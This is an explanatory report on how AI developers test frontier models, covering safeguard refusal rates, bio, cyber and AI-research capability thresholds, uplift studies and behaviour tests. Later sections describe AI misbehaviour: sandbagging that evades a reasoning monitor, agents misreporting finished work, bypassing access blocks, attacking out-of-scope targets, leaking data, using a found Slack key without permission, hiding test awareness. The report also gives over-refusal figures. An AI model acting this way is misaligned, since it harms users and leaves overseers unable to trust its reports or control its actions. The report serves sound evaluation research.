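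SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this for Astra with a test called BioTIER. According to OpenAI, the safeguarded system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. The system also blocked 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1% for Sol.

The balance changes when most users mean no harm. Suppose that 100 out of every 100,000 biology requests are harmful and that the test rates apply to all these requests. Compared with Sol, Astra would stop about 17 more harmful requests and block about 3,700 more harmless ones. This may still be worthwhile if one of the 17 could contribute to a biological weapon, but blocking so many harmless requests could also drive researchers to a less careful competitor. The test rates are only a rough guide, because BioTIER counts evasive answers as refusals and,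 as SecureBio has pointed out, the answers a system does give can vary greatly in risk.

In cybersecurity, the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Companies often want a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration that someone could attack a flaw, to help them decide which flaws to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Under the programme, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, so some safeguards remained in place. A developer that uses this approach has to test each level of access separately. OpenAI also warned that the standard safeguards would sometimes interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, particularly during long agent runs.

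Anthropic's paired releases allow a more direct measure of how much safeguards lower performance, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The loss came from cyber safeguards that reacted to tasks with no cyber content. Anthropic kept the arrangement for its latest pair, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the safeguards are still the only difference. Apart from sampling error, any gap between the pair's scores on the same test is therefore due to the safeguards. OpenAI's figures for standard and Daybreak Blue access to Astra permit a similar comparison, but only on cyber tasks.

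When Fable's classifiers flag a request, the system may pass it to an older, weaker fallback model instead of refusing it. This makes false alarms less disruptive for users but gives attackers another model to target. paddo points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 release ran on the fallback model. A red team that tested only the new model would have missed all of them.

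## Testing for dangerous capabilities

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on what the model can do. If a model knows little virology, an attacker who gets past its refusals learns little about the subject. Developers therefore also test what a model could do by itself or for someone who got past its safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the aim as determining whether a model has abilities that could increase risks to public safety and security.

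### From a threat model to a threshold

Testing for dangerous capabilities starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI fully tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm, and there must be a threat model in which the harm is that severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement currently qualify.

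Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

The next step is to find what currently stops most attackers. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing experiments. Having a model coach a beginner through making a weapon would be unsafe, so OpenAI tests models with written questions about failed experiments. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then wrote three questions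 about each. Each question introduces a realistic mistake and describes the failed result, and the model has to identify the mistake and correct it.

A model's score on such a test means little without human scores to compare it with. On a virology test of 322 questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and the 78th-percentile score was 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% and used it as its indicative threshold, a score that counts as evidence, but not proof, that the model has reached the capability threshold. For two other tests, it used the 80th percentile of expert scores. For a fourth, it used the accuracy of the most common expert answer to each question, which was 80%. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so its 80th-percentile threshold is roughly the third-best score, and recruiting a few different experts could have moved it by several points.

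### Astra's biology results

OpenAI gives two scores for Astra on each of its four tests for the High threshold:

| Test | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (published procedures) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

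Astra is above the threshold on two tests by its raw score and on three after the adjustment. The adjustment is necessary because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse some biology requests, and a refusal earns no marks even if the model knows the answer. OpenAI identifies the refusals and counts them all as correct:

refusal-adjusted score = (correct answers + refusals) / all questions

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions. Astra's raw score of 63.33% corresponds to 38 correct answers, and its adjusted score of 90% to 54. The difference is the 16 questions that it refused or did not fully answer. If it had answered them all, its score would have been between those two figures. It would have needed to get ten of the 16 right to reach the threshold, and guessing at random among the four options would have given it about four.

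SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from the calculation. That method would give 38 out of 44 (86%) on the tacit-knowledge test, and about 60% on virology, 57% on TroubleshootingBench and 43% on ProtocolQA, so the model would exceed the thresholds on the same three tests. This is a fair estimate if the model is as good at the questions it refuses as at the others. OpenAI's upper bound doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is a safer basis for decisions about safeguards. However, it is a poor measure of progress, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

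On ProtocolQA, even the upper bound is almost nine points below the threshold. But the four tests measure overlapping kinds of troubleshooting rather than separate abilities that an attacker needs, so one clear failure may not be enough to conclude that Astra is below High. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies could change this conclusion. It also thinks that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, and is considering retiring both.

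OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, an earlier product that could act on the web. It treated the model as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

### Getting the model to do its best

The adjusted score is an upper bound only with respect to refusals. OpenAI otherwise considers its results a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs, different tools or fine-tuning might reveal abilities that the tests missed. Trying to draw out as much of a model's ability as possible is called elicitation.

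A test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much a model's results can depend on the time, tokens and information it is given. The model receives measurements of some RNA sequences, works out how sequence relates to function, and designs new sequences that should score higher. In the basic version, it has two hours of tool use and a million tokens. In another version, it has 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure in the second version, with the same weights. An attacker with enough time can also return to a problem with notes from earlier failures.

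Developers can get around refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. This is better than guessing what the ordinary model would have said, but the two versions can differ in other ways. On a test of how mutations change a human protein's activity, helpful-only Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.40. On a test of how well certain viruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary model 0.42. OpenAI uses the higher score. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or did poorly on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic suspects that some of this version's weaknesses, such as overly optimistic plans, were more pronounced than in the finished model.

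Elicitation also fails if a model deliberately performs below its ability, which is called sandbagging. A low score then doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI's framework requires evaluators either to use a method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. To test whether they could detect it, OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but gives no sign that it does so unasked.

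### Ruling a danger out and showing that it exists

Most of these tests are better at ruling out a danger than at showing that it exists. If a model cannot find the mistake in a written procedure, even after evaluators have tried to get its best performance, it is unlikely to be much use to a beginner whose real experiment has failed. If it can, the test no longer helps rule out the danger, but the beginner may still fail for many other reasons. Anthropic describes its automated biology tests as necessary but not sufficient for a judgement about risk.

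Showing that a model has a dangerous capability takes a much more realistic test than concluding that the capability cannot be ruled out. Such a test is rarely possible in biology, but in cybersecurity an evaluator can install a real browser on an isolated machine and let the model attack it. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it later concluded that the model had reached that threshold.

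A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets.

OpenAI's experts tested this on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. This restriction matters because human researchers usually point AI at promising parts of the code and stop it from following dead ends.

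Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version. Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. It took less than 12 hours to find a new flaw in the operating system and use it to turn limited access into much wider control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the product names and technical details.

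These results prove that Astra can attack at least two well-protected products without expert guidance. The first condition requires "many", so deciding that two products met the threshold still took judgement. Other tests supported the conclusion. On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based almost entirely on previously unknown flaws, Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one, and neither could have learned the answers from published reports. The perfect ExploitBench score is weaker evidence because of possible contamination. The outside firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An evaluator who waited for proof against a long list of systems would have risked treating a Critical model as a less dangerous one in the meantime.

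Faulty grading can make scores too low in these tests too, as it did on SWE-bench Verified. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can find 183 known flaws in browser engines. OpenAI found that the public grader could not always trace an attack to the right part of the code, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the model's work and checks whether repairing the intended files stops the attack.

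### How the Critical thresholds in biology were chosen

At the Critical level in biology, there is often no expert score to copy, because the tasks involve predictions that few people could make unaided. OpenAI used four tests with laboratory data:

| What the model predicts | Measure | Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package | Rank correlation | 0.528 | 0.600 |
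| How mutations affect the protein SHP2 | R² (share of variation explained) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells of different mammals | Composite score | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve | Average loss (lower is better) | 13.13 | 9.40 |

OpenAI set the thresholds for the last three through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also used a statistical baseline built from mutations that recurred in other runs of the experiment. It calls all four thresholds preliminary and says the three new ones were difficult to set. The experts had to judge what score on a harmless prediction task would indicate an ability to design a dangerous pathogen, and no one has a set of known dangerous models against which to check their answers.

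For now, the exact thresholds matter little on the three new tests. The SHP2 threshold would have to fall by a third before Astra reached it, and the coronavirus threshold by even more. Scores on the gene-therapy test are closer to the threshold. A threshold of 0.50 would have been just as easy to defend, and both Astra and Sol, which scored 0.529, would have exceeded it.

A more serious weakness is that all four tests are proxies for a single obstacle, the design of new agents. A two-day workshop that OpenAI held with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped it identify five obstacles: creative ideas, design of new agents, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. A model that was mediocre at predicting mutations but very good at running an automated laboratory could be dangerous by a route the tests do not cover. OpenAI says it is expanding the assessment to other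 routes.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be an improvement equal to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

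One test uses 41 real problems from OpenAI's research experiments that took experienced staff hours or days to solve. Astra scored 78.05%, which is 32 of the 41. This was better than Sol but below the indicative threshold for High. In another, NanoGPT, an agent has one graphics chip and tries to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard:

score = (baseline time − new time) / baseline time

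The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it would cut an hour of training to about 17 minutes. PostTrainBench Lite gives an agent five hours to post-train a raw model. The agent scores 0 if its version is no better than the raw model and 1 if it matches a version post-trained by professionals. For example, if the raw model gets 20% on a task, the professionals' version 60% and the agent's version 50%, the agent scores 0.75. Another AI model checks for cheating, such as training on the test answers, and gives those attempts 0.

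Astra beat Sol on NanoGPT and did well at writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, but OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached High. OpenAI points out that tuning a small training run is very different from designing and managing one that uses thousands of chips. These tests also have a clear measure of improvement, such as less time or fewer errors. Much of a researcher's value comes from choosing which question is worth the computing time, and none of the scores measures that well.

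Anthropic has largely stopped using automated research tasks to decide whether a model crosses its threshold for AI research capability. Recent models beat the best human results on many of these tasks, so it did not run them on Mythos 5.1. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. To judge the first condition, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model, which often stated guesses as facts and failed to verify important claims. For the second, it looked for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI and did not find one.

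This addresses the question more directly than a benchmark does, but Anthropic has redacted many of its measures of acceleration, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also says it is less confident than before, partly because it sees early signs of acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the successor, Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) found it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

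### Thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's biological thresholds resemble OpenAI's. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2.

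The two companies set different thresholds even on the same test. On the virology questions, Anthropic uses the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI chose 31%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and Astra 55.78%, both far above either threshold, so the choice no longer affects the result. The choice of threshold matters more on the gene-therapy virus task. Anthropic flags a model if its reasoning alone beats a simple use of ESM-2, a free protein model, and Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI's threshold is about twice ESM-2's score on OpenAI's version of the task, so Astra counts as below it despite easily beating ESM-2. The tasks differ, since Astra had 5,000 labelled examples to learn from, but the companies also differ on what result should cause concern.

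Anthropic gives more weight to people's judgement of how the model performs over a long project. Experts who planned attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The median rating in biology was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4. Reviewers found errors of scale, doses that turned out to be guesses, and few original ideas. Users without relevant expertise were less likely to catch the errors.

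In a second exercise, by contrast, the model seemed to largely substitute for scarce expertise, though the exercise covered only one field and five teams. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease experts did slightly better on average, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without such an expert beat one of those two on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because of its weak original thinking and poor strategic judgement, but applied wider biology safeguards than it had for weaker models.

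The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Any claim that a model is below a threshold therefore needs to include the threshold's date and wording.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. OpenAI does not track manipulation in its framework, and Anthropic's experience suggests that manipulation is hard to test. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range linked to one of Anthropic's manipulation thresholds, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated people as targets.

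Google DeepMind (2025) combines a wider assessment of the model with early-warning tests, which are meant to give notice before a model becomes dangerous. According to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level. The alert threshold serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's indicative threshold.

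In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a second kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain areas of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness, abilities that could help a model evade oversight. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the new levels an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The same objection applies to any developer that chooses its own tests and thresholds and interprets the results itself.

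### Do the tests track real harm?

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the results of biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare how well one group of people does with a model and another does without it.

Language models help novices substantially on written and computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and made their odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high. The exception was a long virology task, on which the group with models scored 0.534 and the group without them scored 0.582. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and the researchers suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model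 would have helped most.

The benefit of language models was much less clear in the laboratory. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks modelled on recovering a virus from its genetic material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

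This is evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. By the usual approximation, a study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The models may also have helped with one step, growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with models succeeded at this step, compared with 63% of the others. The difference was not quite significant among all participants, and this was one of several tasks the researchers compared.

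Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models often gave bad advice. This is a different cause from the obvious one, that written advice cannot replace practice. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

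The 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, so correct advice might not have brought everyone to 41%. Still, better models can fix the problem of wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial therefore gives little reason for confidence about Astra or Mythos 5.1.

Researchers also disagree about whether laboratory skill is the right obstacle to measure. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection. If this is right, a model could add to the danger mainly at other steps, such as planning, and a low score on troubleshooting questions would be weaker evidence of safety than OpenAI's threat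 model implies.

A larger trial with current models would resolve more uncertainty than another set of questions, but it would be slow. Participants in Active Site's trial used models from mid-2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models by September. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. When a model does advance the frontier, its developer usually has to decide about safeguards before a trial of it could finish.

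## Testing how the model behaves

A capability test measures what a model can do when an evaluator pushes it as hard as possible. Evaluators also measure what the model tends to do without that pressure, which they call its propensities. Astra can break out of a browser's sandbox when told to, but that doesn't show whether it would break into a system nobody had asked it to touch. To measure a propensity, evaluators give the model a task in which bad behaviour is possible, and often tempting, and count how often it occurs. Some faults require no special ability, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

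### Harmful requests and needless refusals

OpenAI tests how its models respond to harmful requests by using conversations based on difficult examples from real use, in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. The score is the share of replies, or of actions in agent tasks, that the company's policies allow. A reply doesn't have to be a refusal to pass, but it must give no disallowed help. Because the cases are so hard, the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, and they are mainly useful for comparing models.

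A single reply is sometimes not enough to judge a model's behavior. In the tests on self-harm and violence, usually no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from signs across several messages. In the mental health tests, a simulated user has a long conversation with the model and adapts to its answers. OpenAI then scores every reply, not only the last.

Evaluators measure needless refusals by including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in their tests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. In biology tests without the system-level safeguards, however, refusals of harmless requests doubled, from 1.1% for Sol to 2.2% for Astra. Unsafe answers fell from 5.7% to 0.2% for the most severe biology requests and from 8.9% to 3.0% for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful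 uses.

The scoring method can decide which model looks better. HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, awards points for meeting listed criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before this adjustment, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in Astra's family, scored 59.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 64.1. GPT-6 Sol's answers were about half as long, and after the adjustment it led by 60.8 to 60.5.

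### False statements and deception about the model's own work

To test for factual errors, OpenAI reruns conversations in which users of earlier models reported a mistake. It counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did better than Sol on both measures. Because the cases come from user reports, the test reflects real complaints, but like the fixed set of jailbreaks, it may make a new model look better than it is.

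A model is being deceptive about its work, rather than mistaken, when its report contradicts evidence it has in front of it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't admit that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. Another test measures how often the model makes false reports in coding tasks, such as claiming to have checked something it hadn't. Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, and chose the coding tasks because they tend to provoke it.

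*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found a severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it could not get to work. It mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning but left it out of its summary for the user.

A fixed rule can check whether a file exists or a payment went through, but not whether a summary is misleading. Evaluators usually have another model judge that, and people check a sample of its verdicts. When UK AISI counted cheating in its own evaluations, it revised its AI monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases that staff had identified by hand to see how many it missed. UK AISI treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. In two of OpenAI's tests of Astra, the automatic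 grader reported one violation per test, and a manual review found that both were false alarms.

### Acting without authority

Agents can also do things their users never authorised. OpenAI places its models in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project-management software, and makes the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated. Every task has a safe route to completion. It runs the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user. These are the shares of runs with a bad outcome:

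| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, and Astra leaked data about as often with the policy as without it. Users get the policy by default, so the results with it are closer to what they will experience. The results without it better indicate how the model behaves when its instructions don't cover the situation.

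Other tests start just after the model has met an obstacle, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When a second AI model had reviewed and blocked a command, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, and Astra never did. OpenAI wrote both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have learned them.

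The length of the work also affects how a model behaves, which tests of single tasks would miss. Dots are always-on agents that OpenAI built on Astra. In one test, a dot completed a first task, then several related ones, then a final one, and had to work out what it was allowed to do in each. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another where it didn't belong, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten.

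OpenAI developed its honeypot test after its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. The test uses the hardest problems in ExploitGym, where a model has to attack an assigned target and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI planted another copy of the string in services outside the assignment, where it was easier to reach. Nothing stops the model from attacking these services, but a well-behaved model should treat them as out of bounds, however often it has failed at the assigned problem.

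With maximum reasoning effort and no cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of these cases. Astra never attacked them, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. In a later version of the test, the attack rates were 59.6% for Sol and zero for Astra. OpenAI had not trained Astra on honeypots designed for this test, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

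The later version also gives a way to separate tendency from ability, though only roughly, because a model may not attempt an attack it predicts will fail. Sol attacked in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%, so about 89% of its attacks worked. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna attacked in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%, so about half of its attacks worked. Luna was less inclined to attack and worse at it.

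### What zero failures prove

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A hundred runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and 3,000 such runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1%.

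OpenAI gives the honeypot results as percentages, but they imply a minimum number of runs. In the later version, Sol solved the assigned problem in 0.3% of cases, which requires at least 286 runs, because one success in 285 would round to 0.4%. If Astra had 286 independent runs, its true attack rate could still be about 1%.

Test runs are often not independent. In a test of dots, an attacking model wrote malicious emails and refined each one according to how the agent had responded to the last. None of the 2,638 attempts succeeded, which would put an upper bound of 0.11% on the success rate if they were all independent. But the attempts came from only 100 chains. If all the attempts in a chain would necessarily have had the same outcome, the evidence amounts to 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3%.

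The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, and a small change can raise the rate above it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had Astra label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, so the upper bound is 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that bound.

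Astra's clean record on the honeypot test did not carry over to a similar test by AISI either. AISI simulated hard hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, such as open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra still attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI cautions that the honeypot test covers only two planted services during unusually difficult challenges.

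### Rerunning past tasks with the new model

Developers can test a new model in more realistic situations by reusing conversations people had with its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders with fixed instructions count each known kind. OpenAI uses the counts to forecast how often each kind will occur after release. If it releases the model, it checks the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations.

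For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real ones, and they applied the simulation to earlier releases in retrospect. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's collections of difficult prompts. Compared with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same, the simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but not better on average. Its worst error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and acts as if it had searched the web. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering could reduce.

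Agents are harder to simulate because their next actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original session. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools, using a reconstructed copy of the files. When a judge saw the original and simulated versions of a session side by side, it mistook Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

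OpenAI used this method to compare its models on coding tasks that its staff had set. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it without asking to read messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate comparison on 50,319 tasks, it raised 42 for GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

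The drop from 66 to 42 probably reflects a real improvement, but its size is uncertain. The measured reduction is 36%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 57%. If both models were equally prone to serious misbehaviour, each of the 108 flags would be as likely to belong to one as to the other. The expected number for GPT-6 Sol would be 54, with a standard deviation of √108/2, or about 5.2. The actual number is 2.3 standard deviations lower, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is much more certain, since chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

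This calculation treats the flags as independent. Both models worked on the same tasks, and leaving out the tasks where both were flagged would strengthen the result. Clusters of flags from closely related tasks would weaken it.

A bigger worry is that the monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of Astra's apparent improvement could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The results also can't rule out rare events. Neither model drew a flag at the highest level of severity, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on their rate is about 1 in 18,000, which would still allow some 55 cases in every million tasks.

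### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's tests, Astra's reasoning expressed such awareness in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. A model that voices this suspicion does not necessarily act on it. But if a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is checking. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

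Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent runs without a failure. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. If the model voiced awareness of a test in 506 of those runs, which is Astra's rate, only 494 come from cases where it didn't, and the upper bound for those cases doubles to about 0.6%.

Even those 494 may be less informative than they look, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

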